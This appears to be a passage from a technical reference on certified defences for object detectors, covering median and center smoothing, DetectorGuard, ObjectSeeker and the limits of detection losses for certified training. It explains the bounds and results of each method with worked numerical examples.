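To test how tight the bounds were, Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with DAG, which tries to change the labels of detected objects. DAG lowered recall by only 1.1%, so they concluded that the bound was probably quite loose.

The method's bounds are probably loose. Like the simpler formal verifiers, it bounds each edge of a box separately, so it allows for boxes that may be impossible for any single perturbation to produce. It also treats each position in the vector separately, although one perturbation would have to fill all the possible false positions at once to bring precision down to the certified value.

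But the attack may also have been weak. It took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, while the detector it attacked used 2,000. With so few copies, the stochastic gradients that Athalye and colleagues describe may have made it less effective. DAG is also a poor test of the certificate's weakest part, precision, which accounted for most of the certified loss, because it relabels existing objects and does not try to fill the image with new ones. The true worst-case AP of the smoothed detector could therefore be well above 4.2% or fairly close to it.

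### The cost of 2,000 copies

Smoothing runs the detector 2,000 times on each image. A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per run would need 20 seconds per image, and keeping up with a camera that records 30 frames a second would require 60,000 runs every second. In 2026, Lébé and colleagues still cited the added computation as a reason such methods are hard to use in systems that have to respond quickly.

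Using fewer copies would weaken the certificate, because the estimated percentiles would need a wider safety margin. With 200 copies instead of 2,000 and the same confidence, the bounds would be close to the smallest and largest values in the sample, so two or three outlying predictions could make one of them useless.

### Smoothing the output as a single object

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) removed the need to bound each coordinate separately by treating the whole output as one point and measuring the distance between outputs. For boxes, it uses the Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU, which is 0 for identical boxes and 1 for boxes that don't overlap.

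The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs on noisy copies of the image. To certify it, one finds a radius R such that, for every permitted perturbation, more than half of the outputs on noisy copies of the perturbed image lie within R of the original centre. The smallest ball containing at least half of those outputs then has a radius of at most R, and its centre is the new smoothed output. Together, the two balls of radius R around the original and new centres hold more than 100% of the outputs, so at least one output lies in both. That output is within R of each centre, so by the triangle inequality the centres are at most 2R apart.

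Finding the exact centre can be computationally infeasible, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This approximation weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. They estimate R as the radius around the centre that contains nearly all the sampled outputs. When the perturbation norm is twice σ, their settings require R to cover about 99.95% of the samples, or all but about five of 10,000.

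The method was tested on MTCNN, an existing face detector, using 50 photographs from the CelebA dataset and perturbations with norms from 0.1 to 0.5. In the better of two noise settings, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2. This means that for at least half of the photographs, the boxes before and after the attack were guaranteed to have an IoU of at least 0.8. The guarantee may have been weaker for the rest. Certifying each photograph took one to three minutes.

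An IoU of 0.8 can't be compared directly with a certified AP of 4.2%, because center smoothing compares the attacked output with the smoothed detector's own output on the clean image, which may be wrong. Relating the certificate to the true box also requires knowing how accurate the clean output is. Suppose the clean box has an IoU of 0.8 with the face, and the certificate guarantees an IoU of at least 0.8 between the clean and attacked boxes. Measuring distance as 1 − IoU, each pair is at most 0.2 apart, so the attacked box is at most 0.4 from the face and has an IoU of at least 0.6 with it.

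The task was also easier, because the experiment compared only one face box per photograph. Street scenes would need a distance between lists of labelled boxes, and the obvious choice, comparing the total area the boxes cover, could hide serious errors. For example, if a scene contained a car of 200 × 200 pixels and a separate pedestrian of 20 × 20, and the pedestrian's box disappeared, the IoU between the areas covered before and after would still be 40,000/40,400, or 0.99.

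### Rotated and shifted cars

Rotating or shifting an object usually changes the detector's input by more than a small ℓ2 budget allows. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends median smoothing to these changes for systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. Its certificates cover either rotating the car in front by up to 30 degrees each way or varying its distance between 10 and 15 metres.

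They divide the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and smooth the detector at each one. Any real angle is then close to an angle they have tested, and the difference between the two inputs is small enough for an ℓ2 certificate. The image and the point cloud receive separate noise, with standard deviations σₓ and σₚ. If Mₓ and Mₚ are the largest differences from the nearest tested input, the ratio ε/σ in the lemma becomes

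√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

For example, differences of 0.15 in the image and 0.20 in the point cloud, with both noise levels at 0.25, give √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The median then lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles at the nearest tested angle. Taking the worst bound over all 600 steps covers the whole range. At 1,000 noisy copies per step, this requires 600,000 detector runs per scene.

The certificate depends on an assumption that Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove. They assume that within each small step, no angle changes the input more than the final angle does. This assumption could fail if a sharp reflection appeared and vanished between two tested angles.

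The tests covered four detectors, with 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. The table shows the share of scenes in which the detector is certain to report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the share in which its 3D box is certain to have an IoU above 0.5. The second measure is labelled AP@50 in the original tables, but it is not an average precision.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: confidence | Rotation: IoU | Distance: confidence | Distance: IoU |
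|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs has useful guarantees in all four columns. It contains a Faster R-CNN, so using a two-stage detector doesn't rule out this kind of proof. FocalsConv also combines both sensors but had no certified IoU, so combining them did not always help. Huang and colleagues suggest that the way a system fuses its sensors matters.

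Their bounds are tight in some places and loose in others. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the strongest attack left CLOCs confident in 50.0% of scenes, exactly the certified share. In the same test, 98.4% of its boxes had an IoU above 0.5, but the certified figure was only 53.2%. This gap may come from the extra slack in combining separate ranges for a 3D box's centre, size and angle.

The task is still much narrower than detection on COCO. Each certificate concerns one car known to be in front and the detector's highest-confidence box. False boxes elsewhere in the scene don't count. Huang and colleagues say the method would extend to several objects by aligning boxes as Chiang and colleagues do. That would bring back the problem of entries moving out of position. Huang and colleagues also note that certification can be done before deployment, so the computation need not slow the car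 down. But the certificates then apply only to the scenes tested, and the deployed system still has to run on several noisy copies of each new input.

### Certified AP on COCO since 2020

No published work appears to improve on the certified AP of 4.2%. Lébé and colleagues reviewed certified object detection in July 2026 and discussed no smoothing method other than median smoothing. Researchers have also used median smoothing for other tasks, including automatic scoring of image quality in *Stochastic BIQA* (2024). *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) goes back to the mean and aims for larger certified radii, but for models that output a single number.

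Smoothed classifiers have since improved, partly through better denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image step by step. On ImageNet, this gave better certified accuracy for perturbations with a norm of up to 2 than the earlier family of denoisers that Chiang and colleagues took theirs from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that diffusion models estimate the added noise inaccurately and leave errors that reduce the classifier's accuracy. Training the classifier to withstand those errors raised certified accuracy further.

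A better denoiser is a promising way to raise certified AP on COCO, because the one from 2020 raised it almost tenfold. The gain might be smaller than for classifiers, since a detector needs small objects to remain detectable after noising and denoising in nearly every copy. A 20-pixel pedestrian that the denoiser blurs away in one copy in ten gets no certificate, even if the rest of the image is restored perfectly. A diffusion model used as the denoiser would also have to process all 2,000 copies, adding to the computation of a method that is already too slow for most uses.

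## Certificates against patches that hide an object

Median smoothing lost most of its certified AP to false boxes that might appear under attack. A certificate is easier to obtain if it guarantees only that the detector won't miss an object, and easier still if the attacker is limited to one patch, even though the patch can show anything. The rest of the image stays the same, so any computation that uses only that part gives the same result as before. The defender only has to find some results that the patch can't affect and show that they reveal the object, without bounding how far a perturbation spreads through the network.

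### An alert when the detector misses something

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first provable defence against patch hiding attacks. It runs a second network beside an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN. The second network only estimates whether there is an object of any class at each location in the image, without drawing boxes.

Xiang and Mittal adapted this network from image classifiers that withstand patches. Each of its features depends on a square of the image only 33 pixels wide. Along each axis, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

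⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features, where r is the width of the square and s is the distance between neighbouring squares, here about 8 pixels. For a 32 × 32 patch, this comes to 8 features along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 that the network computes for a 416 × 416 image. In an ordinary network, each feature draws on a much larger area, so a small patch can corrupt most of them.

The network slides a window of 8 × 8 features across the image and adds up the class scores inside it, counting negative scores as zero. A patch therefore can't reduce an affected feature's contribution below zero. If all 64 features in a window score 0.8 for "dog", the total is 51.2, and a patch that affects 16 of them can't reduce it below 38.4. The network combines the totals from overlapping windows and marks each location where the score for some class passes a threshold.

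DetectorGuard then erases the marks inside each of the detector's boxes, since the detector has already reported an object there. If a dense cluster of marks remains, DetectorGuard raises an alert and returns no boxes. If the detector reports a box where the second network marked nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, because the second network misses many objects even in unaltered images. These misses therefore don't reduce the detector's accuracy, but an object the second network misses can't get a certificate.

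To certify a dog in a test image, a program goes through every permitted patch position, sets the affected scores to zero and checks that a dense cluster of marks remains inside the dog's true box. If a cluster remains every time, the theorem guarantees that either one of the detector's boxes overlaps the dog or the leftover marks trigger an alert. Any overlapping box counts as a detection, even one labelled "sofa".

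### The cost of false alerts

With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 4.0% of unaltered images in PASCAL VOC, 1.6% in COCO and 1.7% in KITTI, a driving dataset. AP fell by less than one percentage point on each. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could return control to the driver after an alert. But if frames were independent, a false alert rate of 1.7% at 30 frames a second would mean a false alert about every two seconds. They propose future work on combining information from several frames. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could also trigger alerts, and this wouldn't violate the guarantee.

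Certified recall here is the share of objects guaranteed to be detected or to trigger an alert. On VOC, with a 32 × 32 patch and YOLOv4, it was 24.6% with the patch far from the object, 18.6% with it close and 7.5% with it over the object. Xiang and Mittal repeated the test with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on unaltered images. The figures rose only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so the robust network was the main limitation. Lowering its threshold for marking an object would certify more objects but cause more false alerts.

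### Removing the patch with masks

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) runs an ordinary detector, without the robust network, on many copies of the image, each with a different part masked. If a mask covers the whole patch, the boxes found on that copy can't depend on what the patch shows. The defender doesn't know the patch's size, shape or position, so the masks must work for many different patches.

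Xiang and colleagues draw k vertical and k horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the detector runs once with each part masked, which makes 4k masked copies, or 120 at the default k = 30. If a line doesn't cut through the patch, the patch is fully masked in one of that line's two copies.

The detector also runs on the unmasked image. An object that it finds there will usually appear on many masked copies too, often only in part, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates. It measures overlap by intersection over area (IoA), the share of the first box that the second one covers:

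IoA(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a|.

ObjectSeeker treats boxes with different labels as not overlapping (an IoA of zero). It discards a box from a masked copy if a box from the unmasked image covers more than a fraction τ of its area (0.6 by default). It then groups the remaining masked-copy boxes by overlap and replaces each group with one box that covers them all. The final list contains these merged boxes and all the boxes from the unmasked image.

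The attacker may control every box from the unmasked image and from any copy where the patch is still visible. Let m be a box found on a copy without the patch, and let g be the object's true box. If an attacker's box causes ObjectSeeker to discard m, it must cover more than τ|m| pixels of m. At most |m \ g| of those pixels, the part of m outside the object, can miss the object. The rest must lie on it. The object is therefore safe from this patch position if

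(τ|m| − |m \ g|) / |g| > T,

where T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. If ObjectSeeker doesn't discard m, the final list contains m itself or a larger box around it, which covers at least as much of the object. Unlike NMS, this rule limits how badly placed the replacement can be.

The main results use T = 0, so the final box only has to overlap the object and have the right label. With τ = 0.6, the condition then holds whenever more than 40% of m lies on the object.

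### One car, one patch and twelve masks

In a 400 × 400 image, three lines in each direction, at 100, 200 and 300 pixels, give twelve masks. A car spans 120 to 320 horizontally and 150 to 250 vertically, an area of 20,000 pixels. A 40 × 40 patch, 1% of the image, sits on the left side of the car, from 140 to 180 horizontally and 180 to 220 vertically.

The horizontal line at 200 cuts through the patch, so neither of its masks covers the whole patch. Each of the other five lines has one mask that does, but four of those masks also cover all or nearly all of the car. The only useful mask covers everything left of the vertical line at 200 and leaves 120 pixels of the car's width visible.

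Suppose the detector finds a "car" on this copy, with a box from 200 to 330 horizontally and 150 to 250 vertically. The box covers 13,000 pixels, of which 1,000 are outside the car. The condition gives

(0.6 × 13,000 − 1,000) / 20,000 = 0.34.

Whatever the attacker prints on the patch, the final list will include a "car" box that covers more than 34% of the car.

The car gets a certificate only if this works for every permitted patch position. If the patch moves right, to between 190 and 230, it also crosses the vertical line at 200, and the best remaining mask leaves only a 20-pixel strip of the car visible, which the detector would probably miss. With 30 lines in each direction, the lines are 13 pixels apart, and the mask that ends at the line at 234 leaves 86 pixels of the car's width visible. The patch has 130,321 possible positions in this image, but the certification program needs to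 run the detector only once per mask, because the boxes on a masked copy are the same for every patch the mask covers.

### How many objects have a certificate

Xiang and colleagues tested both defences with YOLOR, a one-stage detector, against a square patch covering 1% of the image. A patch is "over" if it overlaps the object's box, "far" if the gap between it and the object is more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "near" otherwise. The last three columns give certified recall, with the detector set to find 80% of objects in unaltered VOC and KITTI images and 60% in unaltered COCO images.

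| Dataset | Defence | AP@50 without attack | Far | Near | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | none | 94.3% | – | – | – |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | none | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | none | 93.2% | – | – | – |
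| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker certified more objects than DetectorGuard in every case, even though only its certificate covers the label. Ignoring labels raised the share of COCO objects it certified against patches placed over them from 15.5% to 18.1%, partly because the detector can mistake a half-masked motorbike for a bicycle. The 82.3% certified on KITTI is higher than the 80% of objects detected without an attack because the certificate accepts any box that touches the object, while the ordinary measure requires an IoU above 0.5.

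An attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it over the object, so the last column is the relevant one for that attacker. Some of these objects are impossible to protect. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, which can cover many of them completely. On VOC, enlarging the patch to as much as 10% of the image lowered certified recall for the "over" positions but hardly changed it for the other two.

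The method also works with two-stage detectors, since the proof uses only their final boxes. With a version of Mask R-CNN, certified recall on VOC was higher than with YOLOR, at 68.0%, 55.2% and 22.5% for far, near and over patches. On COCO it was lower, at 34.9%, 24.8% and 11.7%. These figures are not comparable with the certified AP of 4.2% under small ℓ2 changes, because AP also counts false boxes and requires accurate positions.

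### Running time

DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as the detector alone on one graphics processor, and about as long as the detector alone if a second processor runs the extra network. ObjectSeeker needs far more computation. With k = 10 and images resized to 1,280 pixels, it took 771 milliseconds per VOC image on one processor and 117 milliseconds on eight. Reducing the images to 640 pixels cut the time on eight processors to about 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames a second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%.

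Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certified more objects when the computing budget was less than about 20 times that of the undefended detector.

### What the attacker can still do

When ObjectSeeker merges boxes, an attacker's boxes can join the correct one and stretch the result across the image, making it much too large. In the example above, a box around the whole image would cover all of the car, but its IoU with the car would be only 20,000/160,000, or 0.125. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defence with alerts could drop the alerts and instead return one image-sized box for every class. Its certified recall would stay the same, though the boxes would be useless.

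Certified recall falls when the final box must cover more of the object. Averaged over different values of T, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for near patches and 4.35% for patches over the object. Xiang and colleagues also built a version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against far patches. They consider the same guarantee much harder to achieve for closer patches. With YOLOR, this version certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects.

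Neither defence gives a guarantee against patches that create false objects. If a box appears only on masked copies, the patch could be hiding a real object or creating a false one. ObjectSeeker has no way to distinguish the two cases, so it keeps the box. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each reported box with a separate robust classifier, but they describe this as an empirical defence.

The proofs also don't cover changes spread over the whole image, because no mask can remove them and leave the object visible. Two patches may need two masks at once. In a trial on 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches near it and 5.1% for patches over it. These figures are estimates, because Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions.

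Finally, the certification program requires the true boxes and the set of possible patches as inputs. Certified recall therefore describes a labelled test set, and a car on the road can't use it to determine whether the pedestrian ahead is one of the protected objects.

More recent work on patch certificates seems to focus on classifiers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, present a method that guarantees an alert for every harmful patched version of a certified image. They call this "certified detection", meaning the detection of attacks rather than objects. The method can certify some images that the classifier already gets wrong. *CertMask* (2025) computes a set of masks that is certain to cover the patch, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. ObjectSeeker's masks already work when the patch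 size is unknown. *MRCert* (2026) deals with certifying images that already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them.

### ObjectSeeker under attack in 2026

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) compares ObjectSeeker with the paper's own defence, which has no certificate. AdROD generates several random variants of the detector for each frame and combines their results, so an attacker can't prepare a patch for the exact networks in use. The table shows how often some of the patches succeeded when the researchers added them digitally to images.

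| Target | Patch | No defence | ObjectSeeker | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Person | rectangle | 68.5% | 52.4% | 17.2% |
| Person | square | 58.7% | 33.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light | wide | 72.9% | 51.2% | 20.2% |
| Car | fixed position | 91.3% | 91.3% | 24.7% |
| Car | free position | 86.8% | 87.3% | 28.8% |

ObjectSeeker gave some protection to people, traffic lights and stop signs, but none to cars. Wu and colleagues attribute its weakness to patches that overlap the target, the case in which it also certifies the fewest objects. Their test may have disadvantaged ObjectSeeker because they used its original settings with a different detector, and Xiang and colleagues say its confidence thresholds need adjusting for each detector and dataset.

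These results are consistent with the proof. The success rates cover objects with and without certificates, and an attack also counts as successful if the box is badly placed, which the main certificate allows. A counterexample to the proof would be a patch within the stated limits that leaves a certified object with no correctly labelled box touching it.

The patches in the table were designed to fool the undefended detector, so an attacker who targeted either defence might do better. Wu and colleagues tried this against AdROD, using its network generator to prepare a stop-sign patch. The attack's highest success rate was 25.7%.

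On unaltered COCO images, the undefended detector's AP@50 was 56.2%, which fell to 55.7% with ObjectSeeker and 54.1% with AdROD. But ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long as the undefended detector, while AdROD took about 13 times as long. The small YOLO model in these tests processes 66.9 frames a second on an embedded computer for vehicles. Slowed by a factor of 96.6, it would process one frame about every 1.4 seconds.

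## Why the detection loss does not measure robustness

Median smoothing and ObjectSeeker's masks are both applied to a detector that has already been trained, and Chiang and colleagues describe their defence as "training-free". A developer could instead train the detector to have outputs that are stable and easy to bound. This works for classifiers because a simple inequality relates the training loss to the errors. No equally useful inequality relates the usual detection losses to errors in the final list of boxes.

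### The inequality behind certified classifiers

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the classifier answers wrongly, some other class has at least as high a probability, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. Counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0,

error ≤ loss / ln 2.

This holds for every perturbed image, including the worst one. If someone proves that the worst-case loss averages at most 0.14 over a test set, an attacker can cause errors on at most about 20% of the images. For a single image, a proven upper bound below 0.693 on the worst-case loss is a certificate. A low loss under attack doesn't certify the image, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

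In certified training, the developer minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Andrews, Kim and Mishra) describes interval bound propagation (IBP) with plain intervals as a popular way to do this for classical networks.

In the toy network from the start of this reference, class A scores at least 0.4 and class B at most 0.2 when the budget is 0.05. The cross-entropy at those bounds is ln(1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.60, which is below 0.693, so the image has a certificate. With a budget of 0.1, the bounds are 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is 0.74 and there is no certificate. Training would adjust the weights to reduce this loss, either by making the network more stable or by tightening the bounds.

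The inequality holds in only one direction, so a high loss does not imply a wrong prediction. For example, a classifier that gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is right if the first class is the true one, but its cross-entropy loss is still 0.92.

### What a detector's loss adds up

Faster R-CNN has a loss for each stage. For the first stage, Ren and colleagues use

L₁ = (1/N_cls)·Σᵢ CE(pᵢ, pᵢ*) + λ·(1/N_reg)·Σᵢ pᵢ*·S(tᵢ − tᵢ*).

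The sums run over a random sample of 256 anchors. CE is cross-entropy, pᵢ is the objectness score, and pᵢ* is 1 for an anchor that matches an object and 0 for background. The second term compares the predicted offsets tᵢ with the correct ones, tᵢ*, for matched anchors only. S is the smooth ℓ1 loss, which for an offset error d is d²/2 if |d| < 1 and |d| − 1/2 otherwise. N_cls is 256, N_reg is about 2,400 and λ is 10, so the two sums have roughly equal weight.

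The second stage has a similar loss for each sampled proposal,

L₂ = CE(p, u) + λ·[u ≥ 1]·S(tᵘ − v),

where u is the true class, with 0 for background, v holds the correct offsets and tᵘ the predicted ones for that class. The bracket is 1 for an object and 0 for background.

SSD has one stage and one loss,

L = (1/N)·(Σ CE + α·Σ S),

where N is the number of matched anchors. The class term covers the matched anchors and the background anchors with the highest losses, up to three for each matched one. The box term covers the matched anchors only.

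For an image with one object, Brückner and colleagues count a detection as correct if exactly one box remains and its class, score and IoU all pass. These detection losses include none of those conditions. They are computed before the final NMS, by comparing the predictions for individual anchors or proposals with class and offset targets.

### Loss changes and detection failures

The following examples assume one anchor per object, a score threshold of 0.5, an IoU threshold of 0.5 and equal weights for the class and box terms. In the last three rows, the object and its anchor are the same 100 × 100 pixel square, and the predicted box initially matches it exactly.

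| Change in the output | Change in total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An object's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 | +0.04 | the object disappears |
| An object's score falls from 0.99 to 0.60 | +0.50 | the object is still detected |
| Nine scores rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and a tenth falls from 0.60 to 0.30 | −0.37 | the tenth object disappears |
| The box widens from 100 to 133 pixels | +0.04 | IoU 0.75, correct |
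| The box moves 28 pixels sideways | +0.04 | IoU 0.56, correct |
| The box moves 20 pixels sideways and 20 down | +0.04 | IoU 0.47, wrong |

In the third row, the nine improvements lower the loss by a total of 1.06, about 0.12 each, while the lost object adds only 0.69. Liu and colleagues treat such a disappearance as a serious risk in safety-critical systems, but averaging the loss over objects can hide it.

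The user also chooses the score threshold after training. The SSD model in *IoUCert* discards boxes that score below 0.15, so a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does not remove the box. Neither does a fall from 0.99 to 0.16, although it raises the loss by 1.82. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 leaves the loss function unchanged, but an object then disappears at a loss of 1.90 instead of 0.69.

The relative weight of the two terms is also a convention. Suppose one perturbation lowers a car's score from 0.99 to 0.73, which adds 0.30 to the class loss but leaves the car detected. Another moves the box diagonally, as in the last row of the table, which adds only 0.04 to the box loss but makes the detection wrong. With equal weights, the harmless perturbation increases the total loss more, but if the box term has ten times the weight, the harmful one adds 0.40 and increases it more.

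Accuracy on unaltered images is of little help in choosing λ. Ren and colleagues found that varying λ from 1 to 100 changed their detector's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Failures that the loss doesn't limit

A detector can fail while its loss is zero or close to it, so no loss threshold guarantees correct detection the way ln 2 does for classification. The simplest case is SSD on an image with no objects. No anchor matches an object, so N, the number of matched anchors, is 0, and the SSD paper sets the loss to 0. An attacker could therefore make the detector report cars on an empty street without changing the loss.

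Faster R-CNN's training loss leaves out many candidate boxes even when the image contains objects. The first-stage loss ignores anchors whose IoU with the nearest object is roughly between 0.3 and 0.7, and it samples only 256 of the about 20,000 anchors. In *Fast R-CNN*, the background proposals used in training must overlap an object with an IoU of at least 0.1, so a false box far from every object never enters the second-stage loss. All of these candidates can still produce boxes when the detector is in use.

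NMS makes the omission more serious, because a candidate that the loss leaves out can delete one that it includes. Suppose box A fits a car well and scores 0.80, while box B fits it badly, overlaps A heavily and scores 0.75. If A's score falls to 0.74, its loss rises by only 0.08, but NMS now keeps B and deletes A. If B had scored 0.799, a fall in A's score to 0.798 would have been enough, which raises its loss by only 0.0025. If B is a candidate outside the sample, its bad position adds nothing to the loss.

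A perturbation can also remove an object from the second-stage loss. Suppose this stage samples 64 proposals, of which four cover a pedestrian and have a loss of 0.30 each, while the other 60 are background and have a loss of 0.02 each. The average is 0.0375. If a perturbation stops the first stage from proposing the pedestrian and all 64 sampled proposals are background, the average falls to 0.02 because the detector now misses the pedestrian.

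Many implementations add the true box to the list of proposals during training so that the pedestrian always has a term in the loss. But that term is for a proposal that the deployed detector doesn't have. The first-stage loss would probably rise when the pedestrian's objectness score falls, but no fixed level of that loss corresponds to the proposal being dropped, because the detector keeps a proposal only if its score ranks among the top 300.

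AP also depends on scores in other images. Suppose an attack raises the score of a false "car" box in one image from 0.60 to 0.75, which adds 0.47 to the loss on that image. If the only real car in the test set is in another image and scores 0.70, the false box now ranks above it and AP falls from 1 to 0.5. If the real car scores 0.90, AP stays at 1. The loss rises by the same amount in both cases, so the change in AP can't be determined from the loss on the attacked image alone.

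### Failures that the loss limits only loosely

For a single matched anchor, a low score for the correct class or a poorly placed box still guarantees a minimum loss. If the anchor coincides with its object, a score below 0.5 for the correct class gives a class loss of at least 0.693, and a box with an IoU below 0.5 gives a box loss of at least about 0.033. The box loss figure comes from a numerical search over the four offset errors. Sliding the box diagonally by 18% of its size in each direction gives a loss very close to this minimum.

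An anchor that fails either test therefore has a combined loss of at least 0.033, which gives

failure ≤ 30 × loss.

The factor for a classifier is 1/ln 2, or 1.44. With a factor of 30, an anchor with a perfect box and a score of 0.95 gets no certificate, because its loss of 0.051 is above 1/30, or 0.033. The factor also depends on the anchor. If the anchor has twice the area of the object, the same offset error moves the box further relative to the object, and the factor roughly doubles, to about 60.

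Averaging over the image loosens the bound much more. Suppose an SSD image has 100 matched anchors, only two of which belong to a small pedestrian. If both score below 0.5, they add at least 2 × 0.693/100 = 0.014 to the average. A worst-case loss below 0.014 would therefore prove that at least one stays at 0.5 or above. But if all 100 anchors score 0.95 and have perfect boxes, the loss is already 0.051, so the bound, though valid, can't certify even this good an output.

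Most of this looseness disappears if the verifier bounds each term separately. The pedestrian passes the score test if either anchor has a worst-case class loss below 0.693, regardless of the other 98 anchors. If the same anchor also has a worst-case box loss below the limit for its size, its box passes the IoU test. In the example, every anchor passes both tests easily.

The same method can cover NMS and false boxes if the verifier computes a class term for all 8,732 anchors instead of a sample. If a background anchor's worst-case loss is below 0.693, its "background" probability stays above 0.5, so it can't produce a detection at a threshold of 0.5. If every matched anchor also passes both tests, NMS can replace a good box only with another box that fits an object of the same class.

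Even then, NMS might keep two boxes for one object. If one box is a third of the object's width too far left and the other is a third too far right, each has an IoU of 0.5 with the object, but their IoU with each other is only 0.2. NMS therefore keeps both, and one counts as a false positive.

Cross-entropy and smooth ℓ1 can support a certificate if the verifier applies them to every anchor and takes the worst case of each term. Such a certificate is hard to obtain because thousands of anchors must all pass. A developer cannot check whether they do from a training loss averaged over a sample of them.

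### Losses closer to the final score

A reasonable objection is that these problems come from old losses, and that newer ones are much closer to what benchmarks measure.

The most direct change is to replace the offset loss with 1 − IoU. The loss is then above 0.5 exactly when the IoU is below 0.5, whatever the size of the object or anchor. The three boxes in the table that had equal offset losses now have losses of 0.25, 0.44 and 0.53, in the right order.

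Plain IoU gives no useful gradient when two boxes don't touch, because it is 0 at any distance. Generalized IoU fixes this by subtracting from IoU the share of the smallest rectangle around both boxes that neither box covers. The loss is 1 minus generalized IoU. For two 100-pixel squares side by side with a 100-pixel gap, the uncovered share is 1/3 and the loss is 1.33. With a 200-pixel gap, the share is 1/2 and the loss is 1.5, so training can pull the boxes together. Generalized IoU is never higher than IoU, so a loss below 0.5 still means the IoU is above 0.5.

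An IoU loss measures how well one box overlaps one object, but its average over several objects may not show whether one was missed. An average loss of 0.1 over ten objects could mean ten boxes with an IoU of 0.9, or nine perfect boxes and one that misses its object completely. The IoU loss also doesn't account for confidence scores or non-maximum suppression (NMS).

Ranking losses address the effect of scores on AP, which falls when false boxes rank above true ones. A false box counts as 1 if it ranks above a given true box and 0 if it ranks below. A ranking loss can replace this step with a smooth curve, such as a sigmoid of the false box's score minus the true box's score, divided by 0.1. If a real car scores 0.70, a false box at 0.60 then adds 0.27, and one at 0.75 adds 0.62. Doubling the curve makes it at least as high as the step everywhere, so the doubled sum is an upper bound on the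 number of false boxes ranked above the car. This gives a lower bound on AP, as long as the set of true and false boxes doesn't change.

The bound holds only for the images that the loss compares, which in training are those in one small batch. Suppose one batch contains a true box with a score of 0.9 and a false one with 0.8, and another contains a true box with 0.6 and a false one with 0.5. Each batch has an AP of 1. When the two batches are combined, the false box at 0.8 ranks above the true box at 0.6, and the AP is 0.83.

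*End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) trained detectors on mAP itself, computed after NMS, so the loss matches the evaluation measure. But mAP changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the method has to use a substitute. The loss is now the right quantity, but finding its worst case still means bounding NMS and the rankings, which is the original problem.

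DETR's loss is the strongest candidate for a detection loss that limits errors, because it includes every prediction. DETR makes a fixed number of predictions, 100 in the original version. During training, an algorithm matches each object to exactly one prediction, choosing the assignment with the lowest total matching cost, and labels the remaining predictions "no object".

Suppose the user keeps the predictions that give an object class a probability above 0.5. A missed or mislabelled object, or a false box, then adds at least ln 2 to the class loss. A box with an IoU below 0.5 adds at least 0.5 to a generalized IoU loss. If C is the sum of the class losses and B the sum of the IoU losses,

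number of failed predictions ≤ C/ln 2 + 2B.

A perturbation may change the matching, but a proof can still use the matching from the unaltered image. If all 100 predictions meet their conditions under that matching for every permitted perturbation, the list stays correct.

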